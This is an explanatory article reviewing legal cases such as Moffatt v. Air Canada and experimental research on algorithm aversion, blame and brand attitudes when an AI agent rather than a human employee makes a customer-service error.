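# Do consumers punish firms differently for an AI agent's failure than for a human error?

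## The same mistake by a person and by an AI agent: what can differ

Firms now use AI agents to answer customers' questions, take bookings, pay refunds and drive passengers. An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a firm or a user with little step-by-step human direction. The deployer is the firm that uses the agent to serve its customers, and the developer is the firm that built the underlying system, often a different company. Agents make mistakes, as employees do, and researchers in marketing, psychology and finance have studied whether customers punish the deployer more, less or differently for a machine's mistake than for a person's. The answer matters in practice because a firm that expects to lose customers over its agent's errors has a reason to prevent them, whatever the law requires.

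The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. According to the decision, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Air Canada offers reduced bereavement fares, and its chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could still get the lower rate by submitting a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for C$794.98 and C$845.38, applied for the refund within the week, and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had given "misleading words". Air Canada offered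 a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Before the tribunal the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, chatbot included. The line that made the case famous, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity answering for its own actions, is how the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, summed up that argument. He called it remarkable. To him the chatbot was one more part of the website, the airline owed its customers reasonable care that the site was accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to think one part of it less reliable than another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (His sums contain two ten-dollar slips, both in the airline's favour. By his own method the damages should have been $670.88.)

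It is hard to tell how much of an "AI agent" this chatbot was. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about its nature, and the conversation took place some weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Belanger's *Air Canada must honor refund policy invented by airline's chatbot*, the airline's chief information officer had described it as an AI "experiment" and hoped eventually to automate every service that did not need a human touch. Air Canada was plainly the deployer, but as Mondaq pointed out, the ruling did not discuss who had built the software or what they might owe.

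### If a call-centre worker had said it

The legal result in Moffatt's case would probably have been much the same if a human employee had made the chatbot's mistake. Seven months later, the same tribunal, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, decided a dispute over an employee's promise in *RA v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (2024). Volcanic smoke had forced a flight from Hawaii to land at Victoria instead of Vancouver, and after midnight a WestJet employee told a family to find their own hotel and promised that the airline would cover hotel, travel and food. They spent $784.90, but WestJet paid only $354.10, citing limits in its policies. The tribunal held the airline to the promise and ordered it to pay the rest and refund the flights. The family won on a varied contract and Moffatt on negligent misstatement, but both airlines had to pay because of statements that contradicted their own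 policies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to fellow lawyers, Hoyle argued that even a chatbot with legal personality would have had apparent authority to answer for the airline, just like a person on a live chat.

The evidence would also have differed. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's false promise, while a phone call usually leaves the customer with only a memory of what was said. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day. The representative quoted a fare of about $380 each way, and there was no evidence that they mentioned the rule on late claims. If the false promise had been made in that call, it would have been harder to prove unless the airline had kept a recording and was willing to produce it. A chatbot's error may therefore bring more complaints simply because the customer can show it to someone.

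People may also explain the two errors differently. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of how computer science students react to a tutor they believe is human or AI, one participant attributed an AI's grading mistake to its limited memory, and another attributed a grading mistake to ordinary human fallibility. These two remarks are at most an illustration. Such explanations could affect whether customers expect the mistake to happen again, since they would be more likely to expect a repeat if they blamed the way the software is built than if they thought a worker had a bad day.

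The two cases also differed in publicity. The WestJet award was two and a half times the size of Moffatt's, and CTV News' *WestJet ordered to pay passengers $2K after offering only $16* led with the low first offer and left the employee's promise out of the headline. Moffatt's case reached the Washington Post and many law firms' newsletters. Lawyers still use it as a reference point, as Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) did for South African readers this October in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*. In National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation*, the technology lawyer Barry Sookman wondered whether Air Canada would have done better to settle. Two cases cannot show that the chatbot made the difference, though. Air Canada's argument was both new and odd, and a first case gets more attention than later ones.

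### Five reactions

"Punishing the firm" covers at least five things that a customer might do or feel. The table lists them, with an example of each for a passenger in Moffatt's position.

| Reaction | For the airline's passenger | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Relying less on the adviser | Checks the chatbot's next answer by phone, or stops asking it | How often people follow its later advice; ratings of trust |
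| Blaming someone | Holds the airline, the chatbot, its developer or themselves responsible | Ratings of responsibility, or shares of blame |
| Thinking worse of the brand | Considers Air Canada a worse airline | Brand attitude, a survey score that usually runs from 1 to 7 |
| Distrusting other AI (spillover) | Avoids the chatbots of banks and hotels too | Trust in, or use of, systems that made no mistake |
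| Leaving or complaining | Books with a rival, warns friends, files a claim | Stated intentions; actual sales, cancellations and complaints |

The tribunal's record shows that Moffatt blamed the airline and complained persistently, but it doesn't show whether Moffatt ever used a chatbot or flew Air Canada again.

These reactions need not move together, and some work against each other. A passenger may never believe the chatbot again, yet keep flying with the airline because it has the only convenient flight, and may come to rely more on the phone staff. If customers had accepted Air Canada's defence, they would have blamed the airline less and the software more. They would also have had a strong reason to stop using the software, since nobody would stand behind its answers, and this would have hurt an airline that wanted customers to take their simpler questions to a chatbot.

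Laboratory findings show similar splits. *When AI-based services fail* (Huang and Philp, 2021) reports three experiments in which people were less willing to spread negative word of mouth after a failure by an AI recommendation system than after one by a human employee, although they blamed the firm as much and were as dissatisfied. *When Chatbots Cause Trouble* (Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on restaurant and doctor's bookings, with 296, 169 and 176 participants, in which people had a stronger wish to avoid the brand after a virtual agent's failure than after a person's. These results are compatible because avoiding a brand and criticising it to others are different responses. The claim that customers punish AI errors more can therefore be tested only if it specifies the response.

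### Per error and in total

Nearly all the experiments compare one mistake with one mistake. A firm deciding whether to replace its call centre has to think about all of them. Its total punishment is roughly

total = conversations × error rate × share of errors that customers notice × punishment per noticed error.

In an invented example, a call centre handles 10,000 conversations and gets 2% wrong, which makes 200 errors. An AI agent gets only 0.5% wrong, and customers punish the firm half as harshly for each error. If the agent takes over the same 10,000 conversations, it makes 50 errors, and the firm receives an eighth of the punishment it did before. But because answering is now cheap, the firm may invite ten times as many questions. At 100,000 conversations the agent makes 500 errors, and the firm receives a quarter more punishment than it did with the call centre. Conversely, if the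 agent made few enough errors, total punishment could fall even with customers far harsher about each one.

The multiplication also assumes that errors are separate events, and with software they often are not. A worker who misunderstands the refund rule misleads only the people that worker serves, while a chatbot with the same misunderstanding can mislead everyone who asks until someone notices. Journalists or regulators may see such errors as one large scandal, which could cost the firm more than the same number of unrelated errors, though a single correction also ends them all. The record does not show how many other passengers got the same answer as Moffatt.

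### How a scenario experiment works

Most of the evidence on punishment per error comes from scenario experiments. Participants read a short story in which, say, a restaurant loses a reservation. Half read that an employee lost it and half that a chatbot did, while the harm and the rest of the wording stay the same. Each person usually sees only one version, because someone who read both would guess what the researcher was testing. The researcher assigns the versions at random, so people who dislike technology or are in a bad mood fall into both groups in about equal numbers. Everyone then answers the same questions. If the groups' average answers differ by more than chance would produce, the source of the error caused the difference, within that story.

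This design has a weakness, because people may think less of a firm with a chatbot before anything goes wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a firm with a human agent scores 5.5 on brand attitude when all goes well and 3.8 after a mistake, while a firm with a chatbot scores 5.0 and 3.5. The mistake lowers the score by 1.7 points for the human's firm and 1.5 for the chatbot's, but researchers who looked only at failures would see a lower score for the chatbot's firm and conclude that people punish AI more. To separate dislike of the chatbot from punishment of its error, they need to measure successes as well. *When AI Fails*, a 2026 paper, compares success with failure for both generative AI and human employees in the travel trade. Failure damaged loyalty more when a human had failed.

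The wording of the question also matters. In Joo's study of moral misdeeds involving AI, summarised in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, participants who divided blame among the parties tended to give the company less when the AI seemed human-like. When they rated each party separately, the company's blame did not fall. Divided shares must add up to a whole, so any blame given to the AI leaves less for the other parties.

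### Reading the numbers

The simplest result is a mean difference, one group's average score minus the other's. A difference of one point on a seven-point scale is easy to picture, but its importance depends on how much people vary anyway. Cohen's d therefore divides the mean difference by the standard deviation, the typical distance of a person's score from the group's average:

d = (mean of group A − mean of group B) ÷ pooled standard deviation.

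By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

In *Users taking the blame?*, participants rated how responsible a robot and its firm were for the outcome of a service. The firm's mean rating was 4.61 when the service succeeded and 5.66 when it failed. If the experiment's three groups were of equal size, the reported standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 1.5, which makes the standardised difference (d) roughly 0.7. At that size, a randomly chosen participant from the failure group would rate the firm as more responsible than one from the success group about 68% of the time. The robot's means were 4.63 and 5.03, a d of about 0.2. This difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced it. Failure may still affect how much people blame robots, but this study could not detect an effect. The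 experiment also had no human employee for comparison, so it cannot show whether people would have blamed the firm less for a person's failure.

### What people say and what they do

Participants in these studies have lost nothing themselves. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), they read about a chatbot's error and rated, from 1 to 7, statements such as "If an AI chatbot made this mistake, I would not use it again". Agreeing is easy, but actually giving up a chatbot may mean forty minutes on hold, and leaving an airline may mean a worse flight or lost loyalty points, so stated intentions probably exaggerate how many customers leave. They may also fail to predict the rare customer who goes much further, such as Moffatt, who pursued about $880 for fifteen months.

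A scenario also ensures that its reader notices the error and knows who made it, while real customers often miss both. Some studies avoid these problems by observing real behaviour. Field experiments such as Zhang and Narayandas's, described in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, randomise the use of AI in customers' online chats. Studies of real incidents track sales or, in event studies, share prices. But real incidents lack a matching case in which a person made the same mistake, which scenario experiments are designed to provide.

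## Trust in an adviser after it errs

A customer who has caught a chatbot in a mistake has to decide whether to believe its next answer. Psychologists can observe this kind of decision rather than ask people to imagine it. They let participants watch an adviser at work, offer money for accurate answers and see whose advice people then take. In several of these experiments, people stopped relying on a machine sooner than on a person. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, which means preferring a human's judgement to an algorithm's, especially after seeing the algorithm err, even when the algorithm is more accurate.

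### Betting on a forecast

The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five experiments with 2,367 people. In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory acted as admissions officers for a business school. They saw the application data of real past students, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted how well each student had done in the program, as a class percentile. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

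The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 90 for a trial round. Participants in the first group each made 15 forecasts and learned after each one how far off they had been. The second group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results. The third group did both, seeing their own forecast, the model's forecast and the true result side by side. The fourth, a control group, skipped the trial round. Before forecasting ten more students, everyone had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten. Each counted forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

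The model forecast better than the participants, though neither did well. In the trial round, the participants' forecasts were off by about 27 percentiles on average and the model's by about 23. In the paid round, the model's forecasts were worth $1.78 out of a possible $10, and the participants' own were worth $1.38. Even so, people who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Three other experiments repeated the comparison with a different task or a different human forecaster.

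| Experiment | Task | Human alternative | Human's extra error in the trial round | Fall in share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (361 people) | Students' success | The participant | 15% | About 40 points |
| 3a (410) | US states' rank by airline passengers | The participant | 97% | About 13 points |
| 3b (1,036) | The same | The participant | 90% | About 15 points |
| 4 (354) | Students' success | Another person | 15% | About 23 points |

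The last column compares people who had seen both forecasters at work with people who had not seen the model. Dietvorst and colleagues charted the shares who chose the model without printing the numbers, but their test statistics imply the gaps to within a few points, provided that between 30% and 70% of the people compared chose the model. In the remaining experiment, all 206 people saw both forecasters forecast, and only the bonus varied. People chose the model least when the target was easy to hit, because an easy target made them more confident in themselves.

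Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both forecasters, and 610 of them saw the model do better. These 610 were still less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it forecast, although in the smaller airline experiment the difference was no longer statistically significant. The gap was much narrower in the airline task, where the model's errors were about half the size of the human's. This may be because a large lead is harder to ignore, but the airline participants also took part online, saw ten trial forecasts instead of 15 and bet on a single forecast.

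Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in humans "after seeing them make the same mistake". Their design does not quite show this, because the model and the humans made different mistakes, and the humans' were larger. In four of the five experiments, the human being judged was the participant, and people may forgive themselves more easily than they forgive others. Experiment 4, in which the alternative was a stranger, comes closest to a customer choosing between a chatbot and a call-centre worker. Watching the model lowered confidence in it from 3.30 to 2.86 on a five-point scale. Watching the stranger lowered confidence in the stranger slightly less, from 3.11 to 2.79.

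A cleaner test has both advisers make the same error. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, describe a 2017 study of this kind by Prahl and Van Swol. Participants made 14 forecasts about the running of surgical operations, with advice from either a computer or a person. The advice was good until the sixth forecast, when everyone got bad advice. After that, participants advised by the computer reduced their use of the advice more than those advised by a person did.

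At least one experiment with a staged failure showed no special penalty for the algorithm. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), participants received investment advice over several simulated days. At first they followed the algorithm and the human about equally (57.7% and 56%), but by the seventh day the algorithm was 16 percentage points ahead. After the advice failed, adoption fell to 54% for the algorithm and 56% for the human. The algorithm lost more only because it had gained more, and it ended up about level with the human. The participants came from an online labour market and may have been more at ease with technology than most people.

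### Surprise, and the belief that machines do not learn

The usual explanation is expectation violation. People expect a person to slip now and then but expect a machine to be nearly perfect, so the same error surprises them more when a machine makes it. People do have high expectations of machines. In experiment 3b, the control group guessed that the model would place 30 of the 50 states in exactly the right rank and that they themselves would place 17. The model actually placed 6 correctly, and they placed 2. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism* (2021) reports a representative survey of 3,086 people in Germany. Most of them underestimated how often such algorithms err, and they were willing to accept even fewer errors than they had estimated.

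Experience cut both estimates by about half. People who had watched the model lowered their estimate of its accuracy from 30 states to 15, while people who had seen only their own forecasts lowered their estimate for themselves from 17 to 8. The estimate for the model fell by more states because it started higher, and it was still more than twice the model's real accuracy.

High expectations do not seem to fully explain why people react harshly to an algorithm's errors. To test this, Renier and colleagues had people read a story in which a recruiter, a loan officer or an algorithm wrongly turns a man down for a job or a mortgage. Some readers learned that the algorithm usually does better than people, and others that it does equally well. The two groups found the error equally unacceptable and felt equally bad about it. Inattention does not explain the result, because the analysis excluded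 the 258 people who misremembered what they had read about the algorithm's performance.

People also doubt that machines learn from their errors. Participants in the 2015 experiments rated the model as better than humans at avoiding obvious mistakes but clearly worse at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) lists this doubt, along with inflated expectations, as a likely reason people rely less on algorithms that have erred. In a set of experiments in 2022, Reich, Kaju and Maglio found that people avoided erring algorithms partly because they assumed that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes, and that people were more willing to choose an algorithm when they had evidence of its learning. The same belief may explain why, in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026), people generalised more widely from an AI's error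 than from a person's.

Participants in the 2015 experiments were right that the model would not improve from one forecast to the next, because it was a fixed statistical formula. But they were wrong to expect their own forecasts to improve. The 206 people in the bonus experiment missed by 29.1 percentiles on average in the trial round and, after 15 rounds of feedback, by 28.6 in the paid round. A firm can correct its chatbot, but customers cannot see that it has done so.

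According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti have since suggested another explanation: people like human forecasters because humans are erratic and so occasionally make a perfect prediction. This may hold for some gambles, but it doesn't fit the 2015 data well, because every group in experiment 3b thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction.

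Researchers have had some success in weakening the aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on such remedies and found a small average effect of 0.23. Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. They recommend further tests of remedies such as telling people how many others have found the algorithm useful.

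### When the machine is the usual choice

Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, showed in two experiments with 1,199 Americans that what other people do matters a good deal. They suspected that people judge algorithms harshly partly because algorithms are newer than the humans they replace. In the first experiment, participants read about a college that screens applicants. Half read that a human officer had done the job for ten years, that about 85% of colleges used humans, and that the system depended on them. The other half read the same about an algorithm. Then either the human or the algorithm took a test and missed 16 of the 30 students who had failed to graduate. The second experiment had the same structure, but the task was finding faulty loudspeakers, and the tester missed 12 of 30.

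At the end, participants recommended either the human or the algorithm for the next five years. The table gives the share who recommended the one they had just seen fail.

| Job | Usual method in the story | Human failed | Algorithm failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Human | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions | Algorithm | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers | Human | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithm | 7% | 31% |

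When humans were the usual choice, an erring human was five to eight times as likely as an erring algorithm to still be recommended. When algorithms were the usual choice, this advantage disappeared in one experiment and reversed in the other. The algorithm's error was still rated worse than the human's, but by a smaller margin. For admissions, on a six-point scale of how serious and worrying the error was, the algorithm's error scored 0.78 points worse when humans were the norm and 0.31 points worse when algorithms were. For loudspeakers, the gap shrank from 0.69 to 0.23.

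The participants may have been reasoning well. If 85% of colleges have used a method for years, it is probably not terrible, and one bad test is weak evidence against it. Tariq and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their story may have hinted at a right answer. They did not preregister the studies, and participants had nothing at stake. The result is still a reason for caution about older experiments. Most did not specify which adviser was normal for the job, and in 2015 most participants would have assumed it was the human. If customers now think of a chatbot as the ordinary way to reach an airline, they may keep using it after a mistake even if they still resent the mistake.

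### What one error reveals

It can be rational to drop a machine after one error and forgive a person for the same error, depending on how much the error reveals about each one's reliability. Suppose a customer thinks a new chatbot has a 90% chance of being good, with 1% of its answers wrong, and a 10% chance of being bad, with 20% wrong. The expected error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. Human agents vary less, and the customer thinks a given agent is equally likely to have an error rate of 8% or 12%, which averages 10%. Before either makes an error, the customer has good reason to prefer the chatbot.

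Now each of them makes one mistake. A bad chatbot errs twenty times as often as a good one, so the mistake is strong evidence that this is a bad one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that the chatbot is bad rises from 10% to

(0.1 × 20%) ÷ 2.9% = 69%,

and its expected error rate rises to 0.31 × 1% + 0.69 × 20% = 14.1%. For the human agent, the chance of being the 12% kind rises only from 50% to 60%, and the expected error rate from 10% to 10.4%. The customer should now prefer the human, although both made the same mistake and the customer treated them by the same rule. In general,

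expected rate after one error = expected rate before + variance ÷ expected rate before,

where the variance measures how unsure the customer was about the true rate. An error therefore does the most damage to an adviser that people expected to be excellent without being sure of it, which is roughly how people regard new software.

By the same arithmetic, giving up on the chatbot after an error is sometimes a mistake. If the customer had seen twenty correct answers before the first error, the expected error rate afterwards would be only 1.6%. If the error came first, five correct answers in a row would lower the rate from 14.1% to 9.2%, below the human's again, but a customer who had gone back to the telephone would not see those answers.

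This defence applies to a customer who drops a chatbot after one bad experience. It applies much less to participants in the 2015 experiments who saw both the model and the human make forecasts. In the first experiment, these participants estimated afterwards that the model's forecasts were within five percentiles of the correct value 37% of the time and their own were 32% of the time. Yet across the experiments, people who had seen the model's forecasts usually bet on the human. The average estimates could have hidden some participants who trusted the human more, but Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people with equal confidence in the two forecasters chose the human.

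People can have other sensible reasons for ignoring an algorithm. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a theoretical model in which a worker overrides an algorithm even when his own information is worse, because following it would make him look less able. This may well describe a loan officer or a doctor, but it has little bearing on a passenger asking about a refund, who has no professional reputation to protect.

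The newest experiment tried to observe people revising their beliefs. In *I Drift Away Therefore I Am In Decisional Conflict*, Wohlschlegel, Jaki and colleagues (2026) tracked the computer mouse while 50 people made 900 decisions in a laboratory. A wandering path suggests that the person is still weighing the alternatives. When people relied on human advice, their mouse paths strayed more and their answers came later, and the opposite happened when they relied on algorithmic advice. Wohlschlegel and colleagues infer that people update their beliefs about human advice more extensively, and that this asymmetry could produce algorithm aversion. The sample is small and the measure is indirect. Mouse paths show how long people hesitated, not how far their opinions moved, and a large revision may need little hesitation. In the example above, the revision from 2.9% to 14.1% takes a single obvious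 step.

### From aversion to appreciation

People often prefer the machine before they see any errors. In the 2015 experiments, the control groups had more confidence in the model than in the human. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg and colleagues found that people used advice more when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among professionals who regularly make forecasts. They relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

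Two large reviews from 2025 pool studies to explain such mixed results. One, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Jackson Lu of MIT and seven colleagues, appeared in *Psychological Bulletin* and combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Coders rated the 93 kinds of decision studied on whether people see AI as more capable than humans at the task and whether they feel the task needs personal treatment. People preferred AI by a d of 0.27 where it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, and preferred humans by 0.50 everywhere else. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) lists fraud detection and sorting large datasets as tasks for which people favour AI, and therapy and job interviews as tasks for which they favour humans.

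People can answer the two questions differently for the same task. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* notes that a recruiter may regard the ranking of CVs as impersonal while the applicants regard it as very personal. The same is probably true in customer service. The airline could answer Moffatt's question by looking up a rule, but Moffatt was bereaved and may have felt he was making a personal request.

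The other review, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), in the *International Journal of Research in Marketing*, covers 440 results from 76,142 people and finds an average d of −0.21, a small preference for humans. Results varied so widely that a new study could plausibly find anything from −1.20 to +0.78, according to the paper's accompanying statistical output, *Descriptive Statistics*. Aversion was strong when researchers compared AI with a human expert (−0.27) and absent when they compared it with a non-expert (0.01). The effect was −0.53 where the AI performed worse than the human, −0.23 where the two were equal and −0.11 where the AI was better, the last too small to distinguish from zero. The reviews also contradict each other on robots. In one, robots raised people's preference for AI, and in the other they provoked by far the strongest aversion.

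The marketing review offers the best evidence that aversion to AI is fading. Its average effect was −0.42 in studies published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those from 2020 on. Judgements of competence and performance went from −0.31 to 0.02, so people no longer rate AI as less able, but the recent effects on feelings about AI (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19) were still statistically significant. According to the paper's abstract, effects are also smaller in more realistic studies. In the output, effects are somewhat smaller in studies with real incentives or actual behaviour, though neither difference is significant, and slightly larger in field studies, which supply only 21 of the 440 results.

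Neither review covers the AI agents that firms use today. The marketing review stops at 2023, and the newest articles in the psychological one date from 2022. In the more recent *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 45.1% of a sample of the American public and 44.4% of US Army cadets at West Point rejected correct advice from an AI. Both groups made this mistake more often than they accepted wrong advice. However, the study counts any rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion, so its figures can't be compared with measures of a preference for humans over machines.

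For a firm whose chatbot has just misled someone, the bigger gap is that these reviews mostly cover AI that has done nothing wrong. Neither codes whether participants had seen the adviser make a mistake. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* lists 83 articles, and only three of their titles mention errors. Some of the other articles also involve errors, including Prahl and Van Swol's experiment with the bad advice in the sixth round. But even if the true number is several times higher, most of the pool involves no observed error, and the decline since 2019 may show only that people now approach AI with fewer doubts. By the arithmetic of the last section, higher expectations could even make the first mistake more damaging to trust, unless people have also become more certain of those expectations.

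### Dropping the adviser and leaving the firm

All of this evidence concerns reliance on an adviser. Participants in the 2015 experiments chose between a model and a human, could drop either freely, and had bought nothing. They had no firm to punish, so the experiments cannot show whether people who give up on a chatbot also leave the firm that runs it.

After reading of John's wrongful rejection, the 709 participants in Renier and colleagues' study agreed much more strongly that one should stop using the erring algorithm (3.38 on a five-point scale) than that one should fire the erring employee (2.44), a difference of roughly 0.9 standard deviations. Some of this difference must come from reluctance to put a person out of work. When asked whether they would keep using the company, participants gave average ratings of 2.80 when the algorithm had made the mistake and 2.83 when the employee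 had, a difference well within chance.

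## Attitudes to the brand after a machine's error and a person's

Renier and colleagues found no difference in people's willingness to keep using the company, but several other experiments have found that a machine's error hurts a brand less than a person's. The largest set is in *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021), where 2,999 people across ten experiments judged the firm rather than the algorithm. In the scenarios, the firm chose to use the algorithm and its customers had no say, as when a passenger meets a chatbot on an airline's website.

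For the first experiment, 403 people read online about HMS Investments, an invented financial firm. Half read that an error by either a financial algorithm or a financial manager had lost the firm's customers money. The other half read only that the firm's algorithms, or its employees, reduced risk for clients. Everyone then rated the firm on five scales, such as bad to good and low quality to high quality, and the average of the five is the brand attitude score.

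| | Firm using an algorithm | Firm using people |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 5.55 | 5.31 |
| Error | 4.55 | 3.63 |
| Fall | 1.00 | 1.68 |

The small gap without an error was within chance, so people did not think less of the firm with the algorithm to begin with. The error then cost the firm with the human manager two thirds of a point more. After the error, the difference between the two firms was a d of 0.55, the largest in the series. (The paper also reports that the error had no significant effect overall, which cannot be right given these averages. The comparison between algorithm and manager does fit them.)

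### Donations, advice and a lost hour of typing

Three experiments measured what people did. In one, 157 people read about an electronics retailer that had apologised for and changed a Covid-19 fundraising headline about destroying "the Chinese Virus". Some were told that the retailer's algorithms had designed the advertisement, and others that its managers had. Participants could give part of their $1.50 fee to the World Health Organization through the retailer. They offered 20.7 cents on average when algorithms were at fault and 7.8 cents when managers were. The standard deviations, 41.9 and 22.3 cents, are much larger than the averages, so most people probably gave little or nothing and a few gave a lot. Refusing to donate also hurt the charity at least as much as the retailer.

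In another study, 233 people read that an advice website had given poor young couples bad financial advice, and could then contribute career tips to the site. They wrote 3.19 tips on average if an algorithm had made the mistake and 2.49 if an employee had. One of the researchers counted the tips. The paper reports an overall average of 2.52, which is hard to reconcile with the two group averages.

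The third experiment is the most convincing, because its 177 participants, all students, experienced the failure themselves. After they typed out a newspaper article, the lab administrator told them that the survey software, Qualtrics, had failed to record their work, and blamed either an algorithm's error or the managers at Qualtrics. When the algorithm was blamed, 64.3% agreed to type the article again, against 42.1% when the managers were. Even here, the students were working for the laboratory, so their willingness to retype the article is an imperfect measure of what they thought of Qualtrics.

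### Less mind, less responsibility

Srinivasan and Abi explain the leniency with mind perception theory, from the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. In this theory, people credit other beings, and sometimes objects, with agency (the capacity to intend and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). People see less agency in an algorithm than in a person, so they should hold it less responsible for harm, much as the law holds people with diminished mental capacity less responsible, and judge the brand more mildly.

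In one experiment, 251 people read about a real recall of 4.8 million Fiat Chrysler cars with faulty cruise control. Half read that the company's employees had made the mistake and half that a computer algorithm had. Brand attitude was 4.17 after the employees' error and 4.59 after the algorithm's, a small difference (d = 0.25). The employees scored higher than the algorithm on agency, meaning the ability to plan, remember, tell right from wrong and so on (4.87 vs. 3.65), and on responsibility for the harm (5.11 vs. 4.53).

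All of these differences go in the predicted direction, but they do not show that one caused the next. For that, Srinivasan and Abi used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. By their estimates, each extra point of perceived agency went with 0.39 points more responsibility, and each extra point of responsibility with a brand score 0.28 points lower. The employees had 1.22 points more agency than the algorithm, so the predicted chain lowered the brand's score by

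1.22 × 0.39 × 0.28 = 0.13 points.

Mediation accounts for about a third of the total difference of 0.42, and Srinivasan and Abi call it partial. Their other estimates make the explanation look even weaker. At a given level of responsibility, people liked the brand 0.31 points more for each additional point of agency they saw in the source of the error. The table breaks down the total effect of reading that employees, not an algorithm, had made the mistake.

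| Route | Effect on brand attitude |
|---|---|
| More agency, so more responsibility, so a worse brand | −0.13 |
| More responsibility for other reasons | −0.03 |
| More agency, so a better brand | +0.38 |
| Everything else | −0.63 |
| Total (rounded) | −0.42 |

On these figures, perceived agency on balance helped the firm whose employees had erred, and most of the leniency towards algorithms came from something the researchers did not measure. The positive route may be an artefact of some people giving high ratings to everything. But the evidence for the predicted chain also comes only from participants' ratings, because the researchers did not vary perceived agency directly.

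The last step in this explanation has another weakness, because the responsibility questions were about "the source of the error", not the company. Srinivasan says in *Sorry, Siri*, an article from her business school, Texas McCombs, that people held the brand less responsible, but this experiment did not ask them about that. Other researchers have found that people may shift responsibility from the machine to the firm. In two experiments by Schepers and co-authors, set at a hotel reception and in a restaurant, people held robots less responsible than human staff, especially after a failure, and held the firm responsible instead. *Who gets the blame for service failures* (Leo and Huh, 2020) also treated the provider's responsibility and the firm's as separate. *The blame shift* (Ryoo, Jeon and Kim, 2024) concluded that robots' failures make firms more accountable. If that is the usual pattern,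 an algorithm's lack of mind should make people judge the brand more harshly.

### When the leniency disappeared

In four more experiments, Srinivasan and Abi tested when people would stop being lenient. They expected this to happen when the algorithm seemed more human because it had a name, could learn, did a task that calls for personal judgement, or talked with the customer. The table gives the brand attitude scores, with the number of participants in brackets.

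| Story | Version | Algorithm erred | Person erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment firm loses clients' money (372) | Unnamed algorithm | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| | Algorithm called Charles | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Twitter shows users offensive posts (310) | Ordinary algorithm | 4.76 | 4.20 |
| | Algorithm that learns from past data | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| University wrongly rejects Asian-American applicants (400) | Error over test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
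| | Error over personality | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Stylists mislead a fashion retailer's customers (328) | Customer only fills in a form | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| | Customer works with the stylist | 3.41 | 3.48 |

Giving the algorithm a name lowered the investment firm's score to about the level it had after a manager's error. Donations followed the same pattern. Participants who might win a $5 bonus offered a hunger charity about $2.05 of it through the firm when the algorithm had no name, $1.60 when it was called Charles, and $1.57 when a manager had made the error. On Twitter, telling people that the algorithm learned from past data had the same effect as naming it.

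The university experiment had a different result. The researchers called a task objective if it involved things one can measure, such as test scores, and subjective if it was open to interpretation, such as rating an applicant's courage or kindness. Participants viewed the university more favorably after an algorithm's error than after a person's when the error concerned test scores, but less favorably, by about half a point, when it concerned personality. The difference for personality errors was statistically significant.

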